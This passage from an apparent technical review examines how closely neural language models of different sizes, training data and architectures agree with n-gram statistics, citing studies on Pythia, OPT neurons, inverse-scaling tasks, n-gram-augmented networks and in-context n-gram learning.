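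Nguyen's main experiments used another transformer with 160 million parameters, which trained on TinyStories for four epochs instead of one. Adding it to the comparison suggests that loss matters more here than the number of parameters:

| Parameters | Epochs | Loss on held-out stories | Next tokens predicted correctly | Distance, 1 token of context | Distance, 7 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
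| 160 million | 1 | 1.43 | 63.2% | 0.692 | 0.275 |
| 420 million | 1 | 1.28 | 65.9% | 0.711 | 0.274 |
| 1.4 billion | 1 | 1.22 | 66.9% | 0.718 | 0.274 |
| 160 million | 4 | about 1.11 | 69.6% | 0.738 | 0.274 |

The distance from the unigram and bigram rules grows as the loss falls, and the small transformer with the lowest loss is the furthest from them. So a transformer's distance from short n-grams seems to increase with how well it predicts. More parameters usually lower the loss, but so does more training.

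This evidence comes from only four training runs on simple children's stories, and small models may not be able to catch up with large ones on a more varied corpus. In the small Pythia models, the effects of word frequency and 5-gram scores had levelled off by the end of training, which suggests that more training steps would not have closed the gap with the large models. A fairer comparison of sizes would match checkpoints by loss instead of by step.

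### More n-gram neurons in larger models

All these results are about agreement, but researchers have also looked inside models of different sizes for parts that respond to particular n-grams. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Each layer's feed-forward part contains thousands of units called neurons. An OPT neuron outputs exactly zero unless its input passes a threshold, so it is easy to tell when it is active.

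The study ran the models on more than five million tokens of text and code to find neurons that act as token detectors. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time that any of up to five particular tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, more than the smaller models, and they covered over 10,000 different tokens. Larger models also had more neurons that respond to specific bigrams and trigrams, and the gap between large and small models was even wider for these.

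The exception was the 350-million-parameter OPT model, whose neurons were not selective in this way. It is also the only model that applies normalisation after each block of a layer, so a small design choice can matter as much as size.

A typical token detector in the largest model responds to "weather" in its various spellings. When active, it raises the probability of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers that of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors lower the probability of the tokens they detect, which Voita and colleagues interpret as the network discarding the current word to make room for the next. The "weather" neuron looks a little like a row of a bigram table, but the researchers did not switch such neurons off, so their results don't show how much the predictions depend on them. Such neurons are also a tiny fraction of the more than two million in the largest model.

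When Liu and colleagues had models generate text by always choosing the most likely token, the larger models' output matched slightly longer stretches of the Pile and agreed slightly more with the longest-match n-gram model. They take this as a sign that larger models memorise and copy more.

### When the common sequence is wrong

Larger models sometimes do worse when a prompt asks for something other than the usual continuation. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which performance falls as language models get larger. One winner, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and gives the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", so the model has to prefer "heavy" to "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily with model size, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Another winner, Resisting Correction, asks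 the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often.

McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models give more weight to what they learned in training and less to the prompt. For Memo Trap, this would mean that a long corpus n-gram, the proverb, outweighs the instruction. This comes closer to showing dependence than a correlation does, because the model gets the answer wrong by following the n-gram. But the researchers didn't vary how often the proverb appears in training, which would test dependence directly. The task is also flawed because a model that picks "fonder" could in principle be starting a longer quote that ends in "heavy".

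In a third task, Pattern Match Suppression, the prompt itself contains the repeated sequence "A, B, A, B, A," and an instruction to end the pattern unexpectedly. Nearly all the larger models continued it with "B", so in-context n-grams can also override an instruction.

"Larger" in this study means more training compute, which can come from more parameters or more data. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of parameter count by using the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same corpus. On Memo Trap, Pattern Match Suppression and three other tasks, performance fell during training, and it fell further in models with more parameters.

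The contest's organisers chose 11 winners from 99 submissions because those tasks showed the effect, so the results show that it can happen, but not that it is typical. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered in large enough models, and that a single worked example in the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on all 11. On Memo Trap, though, the largest version of Google's PaLM still scored below chance.

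The models in these studies are now several generations old. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave some of the same tasks to models that reason at length before answering, and varied the amount of reasoning instead of model size. All the models improved on Resisting Correction with more reasoning, but the trends on Memo Trap were mixed.

### How a model can know more n-grams and agree less with short ones

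In the proverb, a bigram model predicts from "grow" alone and might give "up" a probability of 0.3 and "fonder" 0.001. A network that has stored the whole proverb might give "fonder" 0.9. The variational distance between the two predictions is then about 0.9, and it is large because the network has learned a longer n-gram. Every long sequence of this kind that a network learns moves its predictions away from the bigram model's.

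A larger model can rely less on bigrams without forgetting them. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks stopped improving at around 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the whole model. That is a seventh of a 70-million-parameter model and a hundredth of a billion-parameter one. A large model can therefore keep its bigram knowledge in a small share of its parameters and use the rest for longer sequences or for cues that no n-gram contains, such as the topic of a passage.

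The regression's fit drops for the largest Pythia models, so they probably use cues other than 5-grams. They probably also store more long sequences, as Memo Trap suggests. But the regression includes nothing longer than a 5-gram, so it can't show whether a model predicted a word by recalling a ten-word phrase or by understanding the sentence.

### What n-gram tables add to networks of different sizes

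The perplexity gain from mixing n-gram predictions into a network's own, which the second section described for GPT-J, can also be compared across model sizes. Liu and colleagues used a weighted average:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \lambda \, P_{\text{n-gram}}(w \mid \text{context}) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{neural}}(w \mid \text{context})$$

They tuned λ on validation text, with one value for contexts that had only a single recorded continuation and another for the rest. They measured how much of the gap between the network's perplexity and a perfect score of 1 the mixture closed. For GPT-J, for example, the mixture closed 0.66 of a gap of 5.51, or 12%. With counts from the Pile, the results on the Pile's test set included these:

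| Model | Parameters | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with n-gram counts | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 22.86 | 13.58 | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 14.08 | 10.79 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 8.61 | 7.36 | 16% |
| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 5.83 | 5.06 | 16% |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 12% |

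Within each family, the gain from adding n-gram counts mostly shrinks as the models grow, which fits the idea that larger models have already stored more of the information in the counts. But training data matters at least as much as size. GPT-2 with 1.6 billion parameters gained about twice as much as GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, probably because GPT-Neo had trained on the Pile and GPT-2 had not. When Liu and colleagues added counts from a second corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the gain for the largest Llama-2 model rose from 12% to 19%. With both sets of counts, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached a perplexity of 4.42, lower than the 70-billion-parameter model without counts.

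The counts help partly because they are sometimes right where the network is badly wrong. When Llama-2 gave the correct token very little probability, the longest-match model favoured that token more than 20% of the time, and about half the time if the matched text had only one continuation in the corpus. The matches are often long, specific sequences, so the gains don't show that large networks have failed to learn short n-grams.

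Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, instead gave the counts to the network as an input, and trained it with them from the start. Their method, COUNT, works in four steps at each position in a text:

1. Look up the last one to six tokens in a table of n-gram counts, and take the eight likeliest next tokens for each length of context, with their stupid back-off scores.
2. For each of these tokens, fetch the list of numbers with which the network represents it at its output.
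3. Multiply each list by the token's score, add up the results for each context length, and average over the lengths.
4. Add the average to the ordinary embedding of the current token, and pass the sum to the first layer.

The network therefore receives a rough n-gram prediction in its input and can learn how much to rely on it. This adds no learned parameters, and the table is stored in ordinary memory instead of on the more expensive graphics processors.

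They trained seven sizes of transformer, from 60 million to a billion parameters. To match a COUNT model's loss on ordinary text, a standard transformer would need 46–89% more compute (57% more at a billion parameters). To match its loss on downstream tasks, such as answering questions and writing code, it would need 6–56% more. Mixing the counts into the network's output, as Liu and colleagues did, helped less. Networks of this size evidently still benefit from being given n-gram statistics instead of having to learn them.

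We can't tell from these figures whether larger models need n-gram counts less, because the n-gram table and the amount of training text also grew with model size. Models of up to 190 million parameters used a 17-gigabyte table, and those of 370 million or more used a 797-gigabyte one. The training text grew in proportion to the parameters, at 10, 20 or 40 tokens per parameter.

The table's counts also include text that the networks were not trained on. They come from a corpus of about six trillion tokens, of which the billion-parameter model was trained on at most 51 billion. The large table keeps only contexts that occur at least 265 times in the corpus, but a context that just meets this threshold would have occurred only about twice in the model's training text. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra data, which a larger network trained on the same text would also lack.

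Extra data probably isn't the whole explanation. Magnusson and colleagues replaced the large table with smaller ones after training, without adjusting the network. Even with a table less than a tenth of the original size, the billion-parameter model beat an ordinary transformer. The smaller tables keep mainly the most frequent sequences, which appeared often in the network's training data. This suggests that the network benefits even from being given common n-gram statistics, perhaps because this frees some of its capacity for other things.

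## How do the amount and kind of training data change the measure?

Neural models agree more closely with n-gram statistics in contexts that are common in the training corpus, and on simple, repetitive text. The effect of corpus size is harder to isolate, because a model trained on a larger corpus usually trains for more steps too.

### Common contexts and rare ones

The loss formula in the first section implies that a network will match corpus frequencies best in the contexts that occur most often, and Nguyen's experiment with seven-token contexts from TinyStories supports this. The experiment sampled contexts from count bands spaced on a logarithmic scale, so it included plenty of both rare and common ones. The more often a context occurred, the closer the five transformers' predictions came to the 8-gram estimate. But the distances varied widely for all but the most common contexts, so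 a context's count was a poor guide to how close any one prediction would be.

Whether the five training runs gave similar predictions was a better guide. When they did, some shorter-context estimate usually fitted well, even if the full context was rare. Nguyen found nearly the same pattern with about 6,800 six-token contexts from Wikipedia.

Part of this result was inevitable, since no single estimate can be close to all five runs' predictions when those predictions are far apart. But the n-gram rules could have fit poorly in contexts with low variation, because all five runs could have learned the same pattern, one too complex for any n-gram rule.

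When the full context is rare in the training data, the estimate based on it is very unreliable, so a transformer whose prediction is far from that estimate may still be following n-gram statistics from a shorter context. In a story about Roxy, the tokenizer splits the name into "R" and "oxy", and "oxy loved" occurs only four times in the training stories. After "Roxy loved to", the estimate from recent tokens that was closest to the transformer's prediction used only "loved to", which occurs 546,806 times.

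Nguyen did not find that the transformer simply uses whichever part of the context is common enough. One test used the 691 distinct tokens that open a TinyStories story. In this test the transformer reads only the opening token and a marker for the start of the story, so a trigram model has the same information. Many predictions that were far from the trigram estimate were close to the estimate from the token or the marker alone. But the counts of the full context and of the opening token did not reliably indicate how well the best estimate would fit the transformer's prediction.

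Variation between runs may partly reflect how obvious the next token is. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between Pythia models that differed only in their seed. They used five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on common tokens and poorly on rare ones. On rare tokens they were further apart than before training, when every model spread its probability almost evenly. (Frequency here is that of the token to be predicted, not of the context.)

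The runs also agreed strongly on tokens that the trained models found very easy to predict, where an n-gram rule fits easily too. After "Once upon a", every run will give "time" nearly all the probability, and so will the 4-gram estimate. Such easy predictions may explain some of the link that Nguyen found between low variation and a good n-gram fit. Nguyen's criterion also takes a lot of compute to apply, since it requires training the same model several times.

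### Counts from the wrong corpus

Michaelov and colleagues' regression fits almost as well with counts from the corpus that the model did not train on, so it mostly reflects statistics of English web text in general. Swapping the counts also leaves the effects of word frequency and 5-gram scores about the same, along with the three training phases.

The corpora are similar, which makes this result less surprising. The Pile contains a large collection of pages linked from Reddit, much like OpenWebText. The test sentences were also ordinary web sentences with almost no names, and a phrase like "in the morning" should have a similar bigram or trigram probability in any large collection of English.

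A test of the training data's own effect would use only words whose n-gram estimates differ between the two corpora. For example, the Pile includes many US court opinions, so "appeals" is probably more likely after "court of" there than in OpenWebText. If the Pythia models matched the Pile's estimates more closely on such words and the Open-GPT2 models matched OpenWebText's, that would be evidence that each model had learned the counts of its own corpus. The regression instead uses all the test words, and the two corpora presumably give most of them similar scores.

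*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* gives some evidence that corpora differ, at least for longer n-grams. It computed n-gram surprisals from six corpora, the largest with trillions of tokens, and correlated them with the reading times of 470 people. Larger corpora gave very slightly higher correlations for unigrams and bigrams, but tended to give lower ones from trigrams up. Two of the corpora, C4 and Dolma, also matched reading times better than their size would predict. The paper suggests that C4 did so because it consists of cleaned pages from the whole web, while other corpora add books and scientific articles or filter their pages heavily. This evidence is indirect because the paper compared the corpora using human reading times, not the predictions of neural models trained on them.

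### Children's stories and encyclopedia articles

Nguyen's headline figures are that the closest n-gram rule shares the transformer's first choice for 79% of predictions on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. These come from choosing the rule by the largest single difference in probability instead of by variational distance. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the TinyStories transformer had 160 million parameters and trained for four epochs, while the Wikipedia one had 1.4 billion and trained for one. But Nguyen also trained three sizes for one epoch on each corpus, and the gap remained:

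| Parameters | Agreement with closest rule, TinyStories | Agreement with closest rule, Wikipedia | Next token correct, TinyStories | Next token correct, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 79.6% | 67.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| 420 million | 79.2% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 52.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 79.3% | 67.7% | 66.9% | 54.9% |

The kind of text therefore changes agreement by about 12 points, while a ninefold increase in parameters changes it by less than one. The transformers' accuracy at predicting the actual next token is also 12 to 14 points higher on TinyStories, a gap about as large as the one in agreement. A transformer and a reasonable n-gram rule will usually choose the same token when one is clearly the likeliest, but when dozens are plausible, they can assign similar probabilities overall and still rank different tokens first.

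TinyStories is unusually predictable. GPT-4 generated the stories from templated prompts, and about 59% of the 2.1 million in the training set open with "Once upon a". The repetition also makes long contexts more useful. With plain back-off, agreement with the transformer on TinyStories rises from 48.7% with three tokens of context to 56.7% with seven. On Wikipedia it rises only from 42.9% to 43.9%, and the average variational distance gets slightly worse after four tokens. Most seven-token sequences in Wikipedia are rare, so the longest match often has only a few occurrences. Agreement with the full rule set, which can ignore or marginalise tokens, keeps improving up to seven tokens on both corpora.

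Nguyen points out that Wikipedia also has an advantage because it contains more distinct n-grams and so offers more rules to choose from. Its training set has 4.4 billion tokens, about nine times as many as TinyStories, and one epoch takes about nine times as many steps. The comparison therefore mixes differences in the kind of text, the size of the corpus and the number of updates. The Wikipedia sample was also small, with ten sequences of 2,048 tokens.

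### N-gram and neural models as corpora grow

Older studies compare how well n-gram and neural models predict text at different corpus sizes. They show when a neural network can predict better by going beyond n-gram counts, but they don't measure agreement or dependence.

Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, trained 5-gram models and recurrent networks on up to eight billion words of news and Wikipedia text and tested them on transcripts of TED talks. The 5-gram models gained less and less from extra data, and by extrapolation, each tenfold increase beyond a trillion words would lower perplexity by less than 6%, and perplexity would never fall below about 73. A recurrent network with 8,192 state units reached 57.5 after training on one billion words chosen to resemble the talks. Choosing the text in the same way would lower a 5-gram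 model's perplexity by about 15%, to roughly 62 at best.

A 5-gram model has this limit because of its four-word context. The networks had limits too, and one with 2,048 units stopped improving after four billion words of randomly chosen text. Williams and colleagues concluded that networks have to grow along with their data. A network with 128 units matched the 5-gram model's perplexity with under 1% as many parameters. A network that small can't be storing the table of counts, so it must be using a much more compact method to predict about as well.

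N-gram models can beat recurrent networks on small corpora, contrary to the earlier belief of Williams and colleagues that recurrent networks now beat 5-gram models at any amount of training data. *Show Some Love to Your n-grams* (Shareghi, Gerz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in 50 languages, and a simple extension of Kneser-Ney smoothing beat an LSTM in 42 of them. The neural models won on larger corpora of European Parliament proceedings in three languages, though the n-gram models were up to 15,000 times quicker to train.

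The result also depends on how carefully researchers train the network. In *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021), a basic LSTM did about as badly as n-gram models or worse, on corpora that included isiZulu and Sepedi. Recurrent models with stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training text, did much better. The restricted LSTMs in the third section beat a Kneser-Ney model on only a million words of English.

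*The Importance of Context in Very Low Resource Language Modeling* (2022) studied corpora of fewer than 100,000 sentences in English, Hindi and Turkish. N-gram models were better than transformers at filling in a hidden word. Of three ways to improve the transformer, limiting its attention worked best. A network with little data may not be able to learn which words in its context matter, so it may do better with fewer to choose from.

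A neural model that predicts less accurately than an n-gram model doesn't necessarily make similar predictions, since its errors may be different. But the pattern does suggest that agreement with 5-gram estimates should fall as corpora grow and the network gets better at using text outside a 5-gram model's context.

### Rare sequences when the true probabilities are known

Corpus counts are a poor standard for rare sequences. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round this by building languages whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText and treated its output as the language. They then trained new transformers and LSTMs on a million sequences sampled from it, and tested them on 500,000 more. For each test sequence x, the error is

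$$\text{error}(x) = \log P_{\text{new}}(x) - \log P_{\text{true}}(x)$$

An error below zero means the new model gives the sequence too little probability. Both architectures underestimated the probability of most test sequences, and did so more severely for rare ones.

Any imperfect model will, on average, underestimate the probability of sequences sampled from the true language. Its average error on them is minus the KL divergence of the model from that language, which is positive unless the two match exactly. The informative results are how the error grows as sequences become rarer and where the missing probability goes.

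LeBrun and colleagues found this probability by damaging the test sequences. They swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens up to 30 times in each sequence, producing 15 million damaged sequences. The transformer gave too much probability to heavily damaged sequences but did not overestimate the most common well-formed ones. It behaved like an n-gram model with too much smoothing.

When one of the transformers trained repeatedly on the same million sequences, its error on them fell to about zero by the fifth pass, at about the same time for common and rare sequences. Its estimates for these sequences came close to their true log-probabilities. A table of counts from a million training sequences would instead give any sequence that occurs once a log-probability of −13.8. One sentence in the language has a true log-probability of −29.4, so if it occurred once, the table would make it about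 six million times too likely. On new sequences, the transformer's error never reached zero, and the gap in error between common and rare ones stayed about the same.

LeBrun and colleagues gave the models 500,000 fresh sequences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in all. The underestimation shrank at first and then levelled off for most sequences, in both sizes of transformer and in the LSTM. The models also did worse on languages with lower entropy, where fewer continuations are likely. Natural language is probably harder to learn, because these languages were generated by a model of the same general kind as those learning them. These results concern whole sequences, not n-gram agreement, but they suggest that some of the models' deviation from n-gram estimates is error, especially in rare material.

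### Corpus size or number of updates?

The fourth section described a test in which one copy of a model trains on fresh text and another trains repeatedly on a smaller corpus, for the same number of steps. A third run, with a single pass over the small corpus, would also show what the extra steps do. With invented numbers, the three runs might look like this:

| Run | Distinct tokens | Passes | Tokens processed |
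|---|---|---|---|
| Small corpus, short training | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion |
| Small corpus, long training | 1 billion | 4 | 4 billion |
| Large corpus, long training | 4 billion | 1 | 4 billion |

Measuring each run's agreement with n-gram counts would show which factor matters.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, ran this design for held-out loss. They trained transformers with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, for between one and 16 passes. They compared each repeated run with a run of the same size on as many fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, followed a simple formula:

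$$\Delta L \approx 0.02\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(\text{passes} - 1) \times \text{parameters}}{\text{distinct tokens}}$$

Repetition therefore does little harm when the corpus is large relative to the network. For the 117-million-parameter Open-GPT2 model, trained on OpenWebText about 23 times, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.005 bits per byte. For the 1.4-billion-parameter transformer that Nguyen trained on TinyStories ten times, it gives about 0.7. Both runs lie outside the range that Chai and Xiong tested, but the contrast is plausible because the Open-GPT2 models went through the same phases as the Pythia models, while Nguyen's transformer overfitted. Chai and Xiong also found that repetition does more harm on more predictable text, which would increase the penalty for TinyStories.

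No one seems to have measured n-gram agreement in all three parts of the design. Nguyen covers the two small-corpus parts, with 160-million-parameter transformers trained on TinyStories for one and four epochs. The third part, a run on four times as many fresh stories, is missing.

The closest substitute comes from the Pythia models, most of which also have a version trained on a deduplicated Pile. That corpus has about 207 billion tokens instead of 300 billion, so these models read it about one and a half times in the same number of steps. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* found that the deduplicated versions' predictions agreed less with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia, and that this difference shrank with model size. The paper attributes this to small models memorising repeated sequences more readily, so that removing the repeats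 makes them favour those sequences less.

This comparison changes both the content and the amount of training data, so it can't isolate the effect of corpus size. Using Wikipedia for the counts is also a problem, because the original Pile includes three copies of English Wikipedia. If deduplication removed the extra copies, the second set of models trained on less Wikipedia text, and that alone could have lowered their agreement with Wikipedia counts.

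## Do recurrent, transformer and state-space models differ?

Small recurrent, transformer and state-space models go through the same n-gram stages in training and end up giving similar probabilities to words in short sentences. They differ more in how well they use n-gram statistics from the current input. Transformers usually do this better, because they keep every earlier token available while the others compress the text into a fixed-size state. There is less evidence on large, fully trained models.

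### The same data in the same order

Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models of 130 to 169 million parameters on the same text so that the architectures could be compared fairly. The models also used the same tokenizer, and each of the six seeds set the initial parameters and data order for one model of each architecture.

From step 80, after about 42 million tokens, the log-probabilities that any two of the 18 models assigned to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the two models had the same architecture. One model's log-probabilities therefore account for at least 86% (0.93²) of the variation in another's.

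All three architectures also went through the three phases described earlier, so the move from word frequency towards longer n-grams doesn't depend on attention. This may be because the loss formula in the first section has no term for architecture. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the prediction task may be the main influence on these phases.

These models trained on about two billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what the Pythia models processed, so the comparison would miss any difference that appears later in training. The test items were also single sentences cut off at the test word. A recurrent state can probably hold a dozen words without much loss, so these items don't test whether a model can find a phrase from several pages earlier. The correlations measure only agreement, and Michaelov and colleagues leave open whether Mamba and RWKV keep bigram subnetworks through training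 as transformers do.

### Which architecture repeats more short sequences?

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, found a difference between architectures in the text they generate. They trained an LSTM, a transformer and Transformer-XL, a transformer that also stores its representations of the previous stretch of text and attends to them, on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia. They gave each model 1,000 prompts of 512 words from held-out articles and had it continue each prompt for 1,000 words. They counted the n-grams that had occurred neither in the training corpus nor earlier in the same text.

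In the human continuations of the same prompts, 6% of the bigrams and 31% of the trigrams were new, compared with 2–3% and 17–22% in the models' text. The LSTM produced the fewest new short n-grams and the transformer the most, with Transformer-XL in between. Sequences longer than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that recurrence makes a model rely heavily on the last few words and so memorise bigrams and trigrams, while attention lets a transformer weigh near and distant words more evenly. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Transformer-XL's middle position is weak support, because its recurrence is of a different kind, passing stored representations forward for attention to search instead of compressing them into a single state.

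The sampling method also affects the counts. Each model sampled from its 40 most likely next words, which rules out many unusual combinations. Sampling more widely gave more new n-grams but worse text, as measured by another model's perplexity. Both transformers had a better trade-off than the LSTM, so the LSTM's repetitiveness is probably not just a side effect of the sampling method.

The architectures behaved alike on text that occurs many times in the training corpus. All three models reproduced the same 100-word passage from the articles on the Boat Race, an annual rowing competition. The passage occurs 56 times in the corpus.

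### After an unexpected word

Given the text "The dog chased the of", an n-gram model that has never seen this sequence backs off to "of" and predicts "the" or "a". A model that relied on the rest of the sentence could treat "of" as a mistake and continue as if a noun such as "cat" had been there. In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) tested which of these behaviors appears in transformers and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM).

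They trained the networks on English, Finnish and Mandarin text, and on artificial languages generated by random rules. For the natural languages, they cut held-out sentences off at a random point and added a common word that the trained model considered very unlikely there. They then compared the network's next prediction with two simple ones. The local prediction is the bigram estimate from the last word alone. The global prediction keeps everything except the last word and averages over the 15 words most likely to have stood in its place, much like Nguyen's marginalised tokens. They also tried mixtures of the two, of which the best multiplies them:

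$$\tilde{P}(w) \propto P(w \mid \text{earlier words})^{\lambda_1} \times P(w \mid \text{last word})^{\lambda_2}$$

A word scores well in this mixture only if neither prediction gives it a very low probability. If one prediction gives a word 0.5 and the other gives it 0.0001, the plain average is 0.25, but the product with both exponents at one half is 0.007 before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to one.

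Whether the last word or the wider context mattered more depended on the language. Predictions from the last word alone fitted the network's well for English and the artificial languages, but poorly for Finnish and Mandarin. Mixing them with predictions from the wider context usually fitted better than using either alone, and the best mixture for English weighted the two about equally. In several cases, the mixture matched the network's predictions nearly as closely as a second network trained on the same data. Word order and word structure don't explain the differences between languages, since Finnish and Mandarin are at opposite extremes on both yet gave similarly poor fits.

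Architecture made a smaller difference. The GRUs' predictions were generally closer to the simple predictions than the transformers' were, so the GRUs were easier to predict after an unexpected word. This fits McCoy and colleagues' description of recurrent models as somewhat more n-gram-like, although a GRU can also be predictable because it follows the wider context.

Bau and Andreas built the artificial languages so that the last symbol and the earlier ones were equally good evidence. A preference for the last symbol must therefore come from the network, not the data. The natural-language corpora were small (20,000 sentences for English), which makes the bigram estimates unreliable and could explain some of the poor local fits. Bau and Andreas also chose the mixture weights on the same examples they used to measure the fit, which slightly favours the mixtures.

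A simple model partly explains the multiplication. It adds up one score for the earlier words, one for the last word and one for the combination, then turns the total into a probability. If the combination never occurred in training, the penalty on large parameters keeps its score at zero. Only the other two scores are left, and adding scores is the same as multiplying probabilities. Bau and Andreas proved a version of this for such models, under assumptions that may not hold for deep networks.

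### Languages whose n-gram probabilities are known

Artificial languages generated by an n-gram model, like those LeBrun and colleagues built, have known probabilities. Researchers can therefore use these languages to separate what an architecture can represent from what it learns.

Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a transformer can represent any n-gram model. To reproduce a 4-gram model exactly, their construction uses three attention heads, each attending to a different one of the last three tokens. The network then combines the heads' outputs into a code for the three-token history, and the output layer converts this code into next-token probabilities. Another version uses n−1 layers instead of n−1 heads.

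Svete and Cotterell's proof covers attention that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. It doesn't cover the "soft" attention used in ordinary transformers, which gives every earlier token at least a little weight. The construction may also need a separate code for every possible history, and a 6-gram model over 16 symbols has 16⁵ histories, or about a million.

*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* then tested learning. The experiments generated random n-gram models of two kinds. In the first, every history has its own arbitrary next-symbol probabilities. In the second, the histories share parameters:

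$$P(w \mid \text{history}) = \text{softmax}\big(E \, h(\text{history})\big)_w$$

Here h turns the history into a short list of numbers, E turns those numbers into a score for each possible next symbol, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Similar histories therefore get similar predictions. The experiments sampled 50,000 training strings from each model and compared transformers with smoothed counts and with a simple neural network that reads only the last n−1 symbols. The KL divergences from the true model over whole strings (lower is better) included these:

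| Order n | Symbols | Parameters | Smoothed counts | Fixed-window network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | arbitrary | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| 6 | 16 | arbitrary | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| 6 | 16 | shared | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 64 | shared | 25.7 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 256 | shared | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

When the probabilities of the next symbol are arbitrary, learning what follows one history gives no information about any other, so a table of smoothed counts is hard to beat. Counting works well with eight symbols because most of the roughly 33,000 histories occur often enough. With 16 symbols, most of the million histories are rare or missing, and counting does far worse, though still better than the networks. Networks are at a disadvantage because they tend to make similar predictions for similar histories, and in these languages similar histories are no more likely to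 be followed by the same symbols.

That tendency becomes an advantage when parameters are shared. A 12-gram model over 256 symbols has about 3 × 10²⁶ possible histories, so almost every history in a new string is missing from the training data. A count-based model has to back off to a shorter history, while a network can use what it learned about each symbol's effect in other histories. Real language is more like this case, since "the black cat" and "the grey cat" have similar continuations.

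However, the transformers' advantage appeared only in the more complex languages. For shared-parameter models of order 4 and 6, smoothed counts did slightly better than transformers in every configuration. The fixed-window network did better than the transformer at every order, probably because it was designed to receive only the symbols that matter, while a transformer has to learn to ignore everything earlier. More layers and more attention heads improved the transformers. Allowing attention weights to drop to zero also helped slightly, as the proof would suggest.

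These experiments included no recurrent models, so they can't rank the architectures. But they help explain why neural networks differ from n-gram models given the same context, as the LSTMs limited to four words of context did. A network that treats similar contexts alike will miss arbitrary details of the counts but predict better than an n-gram model where the counts are sparse.

### Learning n-grams from the prompt

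The n-gram statistics discussed so far were fixed, so a network could store them in its parameters. The architectures differ more when each prompt has its own statistics. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (*In-Context Language Learning*, 2024) generated languages with random automata, which move between a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the model had to predict each next symbol. Prompts averaged about 380 symbols. The test languages were new, so the models had to learn them from the prompt.

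In a comparison of ten architectures, including LSTMs, RWKV and Mamba, transformers did best by a wide margin at every amount of training data. Most of the others did worse than simple n-gram counts over the prompt unless they had a lot of training data.

Akyürek and colleagues examined how the transformers did this. In an eight-layer model with one head per layer, early heads attended to the previous symbol, which lets each position carry information about the symbols just before it. A head in the fifth layer then attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. If the prompt ended in "nh", the head attended to every symbol that had come after "nh". It is an induction head that matches pairs of symbols instead of single ones. Probes could also recover in-context n-gram frequencies, though not raw counts, more accurately from transformers' activations than from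 other models'.

They also compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of several other predictors, over the first 100 symbols of each prompt:

| Compared with | Average variational distance |
|---|---|
| The same transformer trained with another seed | 0.11 |
| A small network given only in-context unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies | 0.16 |
| In-context trigram model | 0.21 |
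| In-context bigram model | 0.25 |
| A standard method for inferring the hidden states | 0.31 |
| The true language | 0.36 |

This evidence is more informative than most comparisons with n-grams because trigram counts only approximate these languages, whose hidden states can't always be identified from the last two symbols. The transformer was closer to the trigram approximation than to the true language. Some of its distance from the true language is unavoidable, because no method can know the language after seeing only a few dozen symbols, and the n-gram models were about as far away. But if the transformer had been inferring the hidden states, it should have been closer to the method that does so.

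Akyürek and colleagues added hard-coded n-gram heads to other architectures. These heads attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last one, two or three tokens. RetNet and GLA, two designs that replace attention with cheaper recurrent updates, had average distances of 0.39 and 0.62 from the true language without the heads. With them, the distances fell to 0.22 and 0.21, close to the transformer's 0.20. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from lacking a way to look up n-grams in the prompt.

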